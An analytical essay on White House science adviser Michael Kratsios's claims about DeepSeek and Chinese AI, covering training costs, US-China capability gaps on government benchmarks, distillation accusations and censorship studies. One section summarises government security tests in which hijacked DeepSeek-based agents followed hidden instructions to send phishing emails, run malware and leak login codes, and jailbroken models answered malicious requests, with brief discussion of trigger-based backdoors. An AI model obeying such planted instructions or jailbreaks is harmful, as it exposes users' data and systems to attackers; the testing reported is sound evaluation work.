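# Michael Kratsios on Chinese AI and DeepSeek in 2025

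## Who Kratsios is and what DeepSeek released

Michael Kratsios is President Donald Trump's science adviser and directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and coordinates science policy across the US government. In 2025 he argued that the United States led the world in artificial intelligence, that China was catching up at an increasing pace, and that countries which built on Chinese AI would come to depend on an adversary. He wanted the United States to develop AI faster and export it, regulate it sparingly, and keep the most advanced chips out of Chinese hands, a strategy he called "promote and protect" in an interview with Fox News. His views carried weight because he helped write the administration's AI strategy. He took office two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best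 American ones, apparently at a small fraction of their cost.

### His career and the powers of his office

Before entering government, Kratsios spent several years as a deputy to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, according to OODA Loop's *A Peter Thiel Protégé Is Leading Trump’s AI Strategy Against China*. He joined the first Trump White House in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer and became chief technology officer in 2019 (Hendrix 2025, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*). After Trump left office in 2021, he became managing director of Scale AI, a data company that serves AI developers. He still worked there when DeepSeek's model came out in January 2025, so other people gave the administration's first public response.

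Kratsios testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 25 February 2025. In his prepared text, *Statement of Michael J.K. Kratsios* (2025), he called China "our most formidable technological and scientific competitor" and cited its progress in nuclear fusion, quantum technologies and autonomous systems. The text did not mention DeepSeek. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Kratsios and Meador Confirmation Hearing Focuses on AI, Spectrum and Big Tech* (2025), reported that senators of both parties described China as a threat and cited DeepSeek's models. Kratsios answered that the government should enforce its controls on technology exports and direct research money to the right places. Senator Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, asked about minimum security requirements for models like DeepSeek's. He replied that the standards agency NIST could develop ways to test such models, and that security requirements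 might follow from the tests.

On 25 March the Senate confirmed Kratsios by 74 votes to 25. Twenty Democrats and the independent Angus King voted in favour (Senate Press Gallery, *Tuesday, March 25, 2025*, 2025).

The post is less powerful than its title suggests. Congress created OSTP in 1976. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023), a Congressional Research Service study, lists the director's legal duties as advising the president, evaluating the federal research effort, helping the budget office review research spending, and helping coordinate the agencies' research programmes. None of these duties allows the director to license an export, penalise a company or set an agency's budget. OSTP's appropriation for 2023 was $7.96 million.

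Kratsios acknowledged these limits at his hearing. When senators asked about reports that the administration might cut the National Science Foundation's budget by as much as 66%, he deferred to the president and the budget office, according to *OSTP Director Nominee Talks Federal Layoffs and R&D Strategy* (Zhang, 2025). He deferred to the commerce secretary on whether the government would honour its existing agreements under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories (Axios, 2025). Kratsios also said that China should not have advanced chips, but the Commerce Department administers that policy. It put dozens of Chinese companies on a trade blacklist on the day the Senate confirmed him.

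Kratsios did have access to the president and a hand in drafting the AI Action Plan. Blevins distinguishes the OSTP director, whom the Senate must confirm, from the assistant to the president for science and technology, whom the president appoints without confirmation and who may have closer access to him. Trump gave Kratsios both roles. In *Executive Order 14179* (2025), signed on 23 January, Trump ordered three officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days: the assistant for science and technology, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. The order lists only the offices. Kratsios came to hold the science post, and the investor David Sacks held the AI and crypto post. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was acting as national security adviser by the summer, signed the finished plan with them on 23 July 2025. Because three officials signed the plan,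 it cannot by itself establish what Kratsios thinks. His speeches, interviews and testimony are better evidence of his views.

### DeepSeek and its two models

DeepSeek is a private company in Hangzhou, founded by Liang Wenfeng in July 2023 and owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a large language model. Such a model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, which lets it write, answer questions and produce code. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment. This design, called a "mixture of experts", greatly reduces the computation needed. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time, on a series of standard tests.

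DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed Washington, on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. R1 is a reasoning model, which means that before it answers, it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps in which it can check its work and try another approach. OpenAI had introduced its own reasoning model, o1, about four months earlier.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how DeepSeek's researchers produced this behaviour. They began with the base version of V3 and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model generated 16 attempts at each problem. A program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether it followed the required format, but did not score the reasoning in between. The training method then subtracted the average of the 16 scores from each score and divided the result by their standard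 deviation. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and only correctness counts. Each right attempt then gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to produce text like the right attempts and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones.

The model's answers grew longer over thousands of rounds of training, and it began to go back over its own steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers from this first version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To make R1, the researchers added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test.

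DeepSeek published its method as well as the model, and chip controls cannot undo that publication. But the researchers added that the method needs hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and "sufficient computational resources", which chips provide.

R1 and V3 are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them. Users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, by the time the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A developer cannot recall a model after people have downloaded it, or ensure that its safeguards stay in place. DeepSeek's researchers warn that further training by others could undo R1's built-in protections. A company that runs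 the weights on its own servers need not send its data to China, whereas DeepSeek's chat app sends each user's questions to DeepSeek. By 27 January, the app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. People who warn about "DeepSeek" often don't specify whether they mean the app or the weights.

Some press reports also misidentified DeepSeek's maker. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump science director says US ‘dominating’ China in AI battle* (2025), the reporter wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had "unveiled DeepSeek, its own AI model". A company that belongs to a hedge fund actually released R1, and the company's researchers signed the paper. The phrase was the reporter's, and Kratsios does not use it in his remarks in the article. How far Chinese rules shape what the model writes is a separate question from who owns the company.

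### What the training cost, and what the figure left out

DeepSeek became famous for the $5.576 million training cost given in its V3 report. The researchers calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Nearly all of those hours went into the first stage of training, in which V3 learned from 14.8 trillion fragments of text on a cluster of 2,048 chips in less than two months.

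According to the same report, the sum covers only the official training run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments", a caveat often overlooked in the excitement. Ablation experiments are trial runs in which engineers change one part of a design to see what it contributes. The sum also excludes salaries, and it is the cost of V3, although R1 was the model that caused the stir. DeepSeek did not disclose R1's additional training cost until the *Nature* version, and Scientific American reports it as the equivalent of $294,000.

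DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million is credible as the price of one successful training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates the computation by applying scaling laws, the known regularities that link a model's size, its training data and the computation it needs, to V3's published design. It arrives at about 2.5 million chip hours, against the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Its dollar estimate is lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumes cheaper computing. The paper relies on DeepSeek's own description of the training, so it tests whether the reported figures are consistent but does not audit them. Still, it shows that the claimed computation was neither impossibly small nor an exception to the scaling laws that apply to other models. The $5.576 million does not show what DeepSeek spent to reach the point where that run could succeed, so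 it is not comparable to an American laboratory's whole research budget.

Investors sold technology shares without waiting for such checks. On Monday 27 January 2025, about a month after the V3 report appeared, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%, erasing $589 billion of its market value. This was the largest one-day loss for any company up to then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. The Nasdaq index lost 3.1%, and Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10%. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train advanced AI, so its future sales looked doubtful if good models needed far fewer of them. The fall reflected investors' fears about demand for chips and is poor evidence of how good R1 was.

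### The first reactions in Washington

The administration seemed as surprised as the markets, and Meyer (2025) described it in Fortune as "blindsided". Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025) reports that Trump, speaking to House Republicans on the day of the sell-off, called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also saw it as "a positive", since a cheaper way of building AI might serve Americans too. The next day, in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, Sacks rated R1 as roughly equal to OpenAI's o1 and put the American lead at three to six months.

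Howard Lutnick, then Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, went much further at his own confirmation hearing on 29 January. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he told senators, "They stole things, they broke in," and accused DeepSeek of taking American intellectual property. OpenAI and its backer Microsoft were still investigating whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's data. Users had also noticed that DeepSeek's chatbot sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT.

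The investigation concerned suspected distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The technique is routine. DeepSeek used R1 to improve V3, and it also distilled R1 into several smaller models that it gave away. Companies object when a competitor distills their models without permission. In the revised version of their R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers write that V3's base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, which they did not include on purpose. That could explain why a chatbot would identify itself as ChatGPT, but it is the company's own account and does not settle the matter. Lutnick's charge was broader than distillation, which requires only questioning a model and keeping the answers, without breaking in. In an April 2026 memo, Kratsios accused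 entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as PBS News (2026) reported.

Lutnick also complained that export controls do not work unless tariffs back them up. The Commerce Department administers these controls, which ban or require a licence for sales abroad of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with slower links between chips to comply with the 2022 limits, but Washington barred its sale there in 2023. DeepSeek's success with the H800 supports two opposite conclusions, that the controls had failed to hold China back or that they had left its engineers short of computing power and forced them to use it more efficiently.

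In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, Lutnick announced that the government's AI testing body, the AI Safety Institute, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would remain within NIST, the agency to which Kratsios had referred Senator Rosen. CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Lutnick also instructed it to assess adversaries' AI systems, including their capabilities, their use abroad, and any hidden backdoors or foreign influence. DeepSeek's models were an early subject of these assessments. Kratsios does not direct CAISI, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, but CAISI coordinates its evaluations with OSTP and other offices.

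## What Kratsios said DeepSeek showed about the American lead

Kratsios spoke briefly about DeepSeek in 2025, usually while arguing about chips or exports. He held that the United States was dominant in every part of AI and that China was catching up at increasing speed. Both claims can be true, but they need different evidence, and he offered little for either.

### His statements from February to September 2025

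Kratsios did not mention DeepSeek in his prepared text for the confirmation hearing on 25 February, but Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, brought it up. According to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Michael Kratsios* (2025), Schmitt called DeepSeek "a wakeup call", doubted that the company had spent only $6 million, and said that American assumptions about the lead "have been shattered to some degree". He asked Kratsios to name the biggest obstacle to staying ahead.

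Kratsios's answer was to carry out the "promote and protect" strategy effectively. He argued that chip controls protect nothing if the government fails to enforce them, and that research money achieves little if agencies spend it on the wrong problems. He did not name DeepSeek in that answer or say whether the lead had shrunk. Earlier in the hearing, he had cited large language models, the kind of system DeepSeek builds, as an example of "American dominance".

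Senators then sent him written questions. He never mentioned DeepSeek in his replies, which appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican Questions for the Record* (2025) and *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025). Senator Dan Sullivan came closest to the subject when he warned that Beijing would push Chinese language models abroad as it had pushed Huawei's telecoms equipment. Kratsios answered with one sentence about promoting and protecting American innovation. Nominees have good reason to give bland written answers, so I would not read much into the omission.

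Kratsios was more direct in a Fox News interview in spring 2025, after the Senate had confirmed him and while he was still working on the AI Action Plan. He said DeepSeek had "revealed" that the Chinese "continue to make progress" and were trying hard to catch up in three layers of technology: chips, models and applications. He said the speed at which they were catching up "is actually accelerating", but called the United States the leader in all three.

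On Fox Business on 6 May, Kratsios again said the United States was ahead, but he no longer mentioned acceleration. "Right now, we're dominant across all three," he said, according to the Washington Examiner. He credited Nvidia for the chips and OpenAI, Grok and Anthropic for the models, and said other countries were "trying very hard to catch up".

Kratsios discussed DeepSeek again that month, this time as a product for export. In Milken Institute's *AI's Horizon* (2025), the transcript of a conference interview, he predicted that once China could make enough chips, it would share Huawei chips "with their DeepSeek model" all over the world, and might even give them away. He thought Americans should keep China's plans to catch up in mind but "not be obsessed" with them. He also said that a model at the top of every leaderboard of test scores "really doesn't matter" if nobody uses it.

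By the summer, Kratsios was even more confident. A week after the AI Action Plan came out, he told an audience at a Washington think tank that the United States was at "a moment of extreme strength", with the best chips, clouds, models and applications, according to CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025).

Kratsios gave a less positive account in his written statement to the Senate on 10 September, *AI've Got a Plan* (2025). He said that the United States had held "a comfortable lead" in 2020, but that by 2024 the gap "had begun to close significantly" and the country had been in danger of losing its preeminence. When senators questioned him that day, he repeated that America had the best chips, models and applications, according to Hendrix's transcript.

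Kratsios's choice of years deserves some suspicion, because in 2020 Trump was president and Kratsios was his chief technology officer, while 2024 was Joe Biden's last full year in office. He gave no measurement for either year. In the spring, with Trump in office, he had described China as currently catching up. In September he said the catching up had happened under Biden, credited Trump with restoring "a spirit of confidence", and did not say whether the gap was still closing.

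### Can a dominant country be losing ground?

Kratsios did not contradict himself, because the United States can stay ahead while China catches up at an increasing rate. Suppose the American lead was 14 months in one year, 12 months in the next and eight in the year after that. China would have gained two months and then four, but the United States would still be ahead.

But the claims need different amounts of evidence. One good comparison on a single date is enough to show that the United States leads, provided it covers chips, models and applications separately. Showing that China is catching up requires comparisons on two dates, and showing that it is catching up at an increasing rate requires at least three, made in the same way each time. Calling the lead "dominant" also requires a judgement about how big a lead has to be, which Kratsios never specified.

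DeepSeek's R1 was a single model released on a single date, so it could not by itself establish an acceleration. Of the three layers, it gave strong evidence of Chinese progress only on models. It was evidence against Chinese progress on chips, because DeepSeek had trained the underlying V3 model on Nvidia hardware. The evidence on applications was mixed. Tim Fist testified to a House committee in spring 2025 that people had used DeepSeek's chatbot more than 800 million times in March, compared with 5 billion for ChatGPT. That is impressive for a two-month-old app, but only about a sixth of ChatGPT's usage.

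Officials and analysts also disagreed about the size of the lead on models. David Sacks told Fox News in January that it was three to six months. Fist put it at about eight months, because DeepSeek's most impressive advances matched American models from mid-2024. Fist thought the popular comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, was "technically misleading" because Sputnik was a dramatic leap in capability, while DeepSeek's models were a close second.

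The US government's testing body, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek's newest model, V4 Pro, in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the most capable models of the day. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months before. CAISI also found that, over time, the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by about the same margin.

If Fist and CAISI are both right, China neither gained nor lost time on the United States between early 2025 and spring 2026. That counts against the idea that the acceleration continued, but it does not refute what Kratsios said in spring 2025, since he was describing the period before then. This conclusion is tentative, because Fist and CAISI used different methods and their agreement may be partly luck.

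If AI progress speeds up, a country that stays eight months behind falls further behind in what its models can do. Similarly, two cars that pass the same point eight seconds apart are further apart on the road when both are going faster.

### Eight months behind, or almost level

The apparent size of the gap depends heavily on the test. CAISI ran V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table shows V4's results alongside those of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, and GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper one.

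| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software (private test) | 78% | 41% | 44% |
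| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning (semi-private test) | 79% | no result | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% | 32% |

V4 is about even in mathematics, but it scores 44% against 78% on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language.

The same underlying difference in ability can produce both impressions. Using a technique from educational testing, CAISI gave each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumed that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. On its scale, every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3 to the power of 2.3, or about 12.5, times V4's.

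If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, a 93% chance of success. The gap is 43 percentage points. If V4 solves a task 97% of the time, its odds are about 32 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 400 to 1, a 99.8% chance. The gap is now less than three points, although neither model has changed. Nearly all models now do well on several of the best-known AI benchmarks, so those benchmarks can't distinguish good models from excellent ones.

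The same caution applies to the 2.7% gap between American and Chinese models in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. That figure doesn't establish near-parity, because a percentage gap means little unless the reader knows the scale. On CAISI's scale, V4 scores 37% below GPT-5.5. If the agency added 10,000 points to every model's ability and every task's difficulty, its predictions would stay the same, but the gap would fall to 4%.

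DeepSeek reported that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. That implies a lag of about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, compared with eight months on the government's.

CAISI's results are more credible than DeepSeek's own. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, whereas a company that publishes its own scores can pick the flattering ones. CAISI also kept some questions private, so that no developer could have trained on them. It took some care to be fair to DeepSeek, using the company's recommended settings and reproducing one of its published scores to check that the model was running properly.

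The eight-month figure depends on how CAISI weights its tests, and a different but equally reasonable weighting would give a different number. CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight, and each test equal weight within its field. Among the nine tests above, the single cybersecurity test and the single abstract reasoning test would each get a fifth of the total weight, and PortBench would get a tenth. V4 trails by more than 30 points on these three tests, which together carry half the weight, and by seven points or less on the other six. The agency's trend over time draws on 16 benchmarks, so the exact shares differ there.

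CAISI's evaluation also has smaller problems. It estimated V4's cybersecurity score from a sample of the tasks. CAISI had not yet published a full description of PortBench, so outsiders could not check one of the tests that matter most. The single ability score also hides uneven results. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, yet scored 199 points lower overall. Finally, CAISI belongs to an administration that wants American AI to win, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the private tests, though it is not evidence of error.

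PortBench, the private software test, seems to be harder and to separate the strongest models from the rest, wherever they come from. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, drops from 73% on the public software test to 41% on PortBench, almost exactly as V4 does. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese models are tuned to pass public tests and do much worse on private ones.

V4 also did well on price. CAISI looked for an American model of similar quality that did not cost much more per token (a word or part of a word), and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare them. Its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher, counting only tasks that both models solved. The difference depends on the task because DeepSeek charged less for text its model wrote ($3.48 per million tokens against $4.50) but more for new text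 it read ($1.74 against $0.75).

For Kratsios's purposes, the price may matter more than the lag. He had said that the best model doesn't matter if nobody uses it. A ministry that wants a chatbot to answer questions about taxes doesn't need the strongest model, and may be happy with one that is eight months behind, costs less and can run on the ministry's own servers. Chinese models could succeed in that market even while American models lead at the frontier.

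All of this describes April 2026. Chinese developers have since released newer models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the eight-month figure may be out of date.

### From American complacency to Chinese copying

Kratsios's explanation for China's gains changed more than his assessment of the American lead. At first he blamed Americans. In a speech in Austin on 14 April 2025, published as *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (2025), he said that America had "become complacent" over the last few decades. According to The Washington Times (2025), he told the same audience that China had risen "thanks to decades of feckless American leaders" and that the United States had spent 30 years subsidising China's growth. In July he narrowed the blame to the Biden administration, telling the CSIS audience that fear had driven almost all of its decisions on AI.

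A year later Kratsios blamed China, accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation in a memo of 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4). In July, after the administration had accused Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, he defended ordinary distillation and condemned covert copying. He needed the distinction because a blanket condemnation would have condemned much legitimate work too.

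These explanations can all be partly true, but they call for different remedies. If regulation and timidity held America back, the remedy is to deregulate and build. If Chinese companies are copying American models, building faster gives them better models to copy, and the remedy is to control who can access those models and how much they can extract. Chip controls alone would not do this, since a company can ask a chatbot millions of questions without importing any chips. Kratsios's original strategy had a "protect" side, but in 2025 he talked about it mainly in terms of chips, research security and infrastructure.

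OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, and China has denied the charge. The American companies can see which accounts send questions, how many they send, and whether the questions look like an attempt to harvest training data. From these logs they can tell that someone collected outputs on a large scale, but not what happened to the outputs afterwards or how much they improved the resulting model.

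Distillation could probably explain some of the catching-up, but much less of DeepSeek's original success than the accusation suggests. R1-Zero made its large gains in mathematics by training on problems that a computer could mark, so that stage needed no American model to supply the answers. The OpenAI text in DeepSeek's web data may have helped the base model. But the company's low computing costs came largely from V3's mixture-of-experts design, and developers cannot learn how to build that from a model's answers.

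The eight-month lag doesn't establish whether DeepSeek relied on distillation either. A company that did would have to wait for an American model to come out, collect its answers and train on them, so it would stay close behind but struggle to get ahead by copying alone. CAISI observed roughly this pattern, but a country with good engineers, fewer advanced chips and access to published research would probably show it too.

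Measuring the effect properly would require training the same base model with and without the American outputs and comparing the two versions. Only the Chinese companies could do that with their own models, and they have no reason to publish the results. Until someone finds another way to estimate the effect, Kratsios's memo is best read as an accusation about conduct, not as an explanation of how China got within eight months of the United States.

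## The warning about Party values in Chinese models and the government's test

Kratsios's second claim was that a country that builds on Chinese AI will come to depend on an adversary. The idea came from his experience with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In the first Trump administration he travelled the world asking other governments to "rip and replace" its equipment, and at CSIS on 30 July 2025 he recalled that those conversations had been hard. He thought Western equipment was better, but ministers didn't want it because the United States had no ready-made package to sell them.

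He considered AI "even more serious". He predicted that governments would feed all their data into models to run public services, including tax payments, health records and permits for national park campsites. He said it would be "a huge problem" if the model behind those services did not come from America. On 10 September he warned senators about applications "fine tuned on adversary models running on adversary chips". He also called China a sophisticated surveillance state.

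These remarks concern who supplies the technology and who might get the data, not what a model writes when asked about Tiananmen Square. The explicit wording on what models write comes from the AI Action Plan, which instructs CAISI to test Chinese frontier models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Kratsios co-signed the plan, but its wording can't be attributed to him alone.

People who warn about Chinese AI often conflate three claims: that a model repeats Party narratives, that it is insecure, and that a country that adopts it becomes dependent on China. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a model could repeat the Party's position on Taiwan and still protect users' passwords, and a country could become dependent on a secure model with no political slant.

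The claims also need different evidence. Testing for Party narratives requires asking political questions, adding comparable questions about other countries, and comparing the answers with those of models made elsewhere. Testing security requires attacking the model or looking for hidden functions that its developer put there. Assessing dependence requires knowing how much it would cost the customer to switch and what the supplier could do to the customer in the meantime, which questioning a model can't establish.

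### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) describes it as the first comprehensive assessment of the company's models by a US government agency. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. CAISI's 2026 comparison partly reversed the cost result.

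The security tests covered two kinds of attack, agent hijacking and jailbreaking. An AI agent is a model that can act for its user, for instance by reading email and running programs. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, hoping it will follow that instruction instead of the user's. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that a model complies when it would normally refuse. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

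For the political test, CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions in English and Chinese about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI attached to the questions "narrative flags" that mark Party talking points an answer might contain. A model's score is the average percentage of those talking points that its answers agree with. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American ones.

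Several of the absolute rates behind these headlines come from Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) and from Daily Security Review.

| Test | DeepSeek model | American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | NIST |
| Tried to send out login codes when hijacked | 37% (R1) | 4% | Ticong |
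| Wrote phishing emails when hijacked | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) | Daily Security Review |
| Agreed with Party narratives in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% | Ticong |
| Agreed with Party narratives in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% | Ticong |

V3.1 agreed with only about one talking point in 20 in English and one in eight in Chinese, which is less propaganda than "four times as many" suggests. Its English rate was roughly double the American rate, and its Chinese rate was four to six times as high. The security gaps are much larger. The political score may also understate censorship, because a model that declined to discuss Tiananmen would presumably agree with no talking points and score zero.

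The political and security claims need separating. In CAISI's own tests, R1-0528 resisted attack better than the other DeepSeek models, but CAISI later described it as the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

CAISI's researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they tested, according to Daily Security Review. They also acknowledged that the cost comparison depended on pairing V3.1 with a smaller American model of roughly similar ability.

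Commerce Secretary Lutnick was less cautious, saying in the official release that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The release does not quote Kratsios. Axios quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies for another phrase from that week, "Huawei on steroids", though it sounds like Kratsios.

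Lutnick's conclusion doesn't follow from the results. If DeepSeek's models were weaker, more expensive and less secure, customers would have good reason to avoid them, and few countries would rely on them. Dependence is a more serious worry if Chinese models are good and cheap.

### Hartford's objections

Eric Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford builds uncensored AI models, so he has a stake, but he makes some good points. He mainly objects that CAISI found no backdoor, spyware or data theft. He also accuses the government of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends questions to China, and weights that people run at home, because it counts downloads while warning about national security.

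He is right about the backdoor. Nearly a year later, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that nobody had produced solid evidence of the backdoor officials feared. But Hartford's proposed check, running the model and watching the network traffic, could not rule one out. A developer could train a model to write subtly flawed code whenever a certain phrase appears, and this would not show up in the network traffic.

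The better reply is that CAISI's security findings don't depend on a backdoor. According to Ticong, CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so the flaws it measured are in the models, not in DeepSeek's servers. A hijacked agent in a tax office could email citizens' records to a criminal with no connection to China, and DeepSeek would never see them. That risk is a good reason to keep such a model away from tax records, but it isn't quite Kratsios's reason, since he was worried about the supplier.

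Hartford also complains that CAISI relied partly on private benchmarks, compared DeepSeek with too few open models, and never tested American models for American bias. He overstates the second point, because CAISI did include one open-weight model, gpt-oss. Still, with so few open models, it is hard to know whether DeepSeek was easy to jailbreak because it was Chinese or because, as Hartford believes, its developer had spent little on safety training. CAISI also tested only one Chinese developer, so people should not quote the 12-fold gap in hijacking between DeepSeek's 2025 models and the American ones as a finding about Chinese AI in general.

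### Censorship in other languages and in retrained models

The finding of political slant has held up well in later research. A model that censors questions about China may avoid all political subjects, so good studies pair those questions with similar ones about other places. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) matched Tiananmen with Kent State, where American troops shot student protesters in 1970, and Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. On 29 of 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China but not the Western one. This is a weak standard, since a pair counts even if only one model treated the two questions differently.

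*InfoOps Bench* (2026) better shows how much models differ. It used 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the claim that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. DeepSeek's V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but 18% of those involving the critical claims, the largest drop among 19 models. Compliance fell by 55 percentage points for V4 Pro and by less than 10 for ten of the models.

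DeepSeek's models also seem to have become more censored in their first year. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) compared successive versions and found that V3 gave complete answers to sensitive questions in Chinese 52% of the time, and the original R1 only 30%. R1-0528 often gave short template answers that read like official statements.

The language of a question affects how a model answers, although researchers disagree about how much. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions, so these scores are not comparable with September's. But Reporters Without Borders, in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, put over 100 prompts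 to three Chinese chatbots and found almost identical censorship in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. The difference might come from the choice of models or questions, or from filters that a chatbot service can add to a model.

If CAISI's result is typical, a ministry in Peru that adopts a Chinese model would see little of the slant that people using it in Chinese see. But CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* found that Chinese models, when asked about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries, sometimes recited China's official positions instead. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whichever country the question was about. This behavior matters more to governments outside China than whether a chatbot will discuss Tiananmen.

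CAISI found Party narratives in weights it ran itself, so users cannot remove the slant just by running the model locally. But hosting makes some difference. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. R1 diverged from a group of mostly Western models in all ten categories, but the version of R1 that Amazon hosts did not. The study does not establish why.

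The evidence on retraining looks contradictory at first. A Swedish-funded study, described by the think tank CEPA, covered Chinese models and new models built on top of them, from ten companies in all. Retraining reduced the Chinese controls, but no company's models were completely free of them. The American company CTGT got a more encouraging result in July 2026, Albergotti reported. It trained a smaller model on the outputs of V4 Flash and tested both with 152 pairs of prompts. V4 Flash claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the smaller model said the evidence showed the Chinese state had held them in "internment-type facilities".

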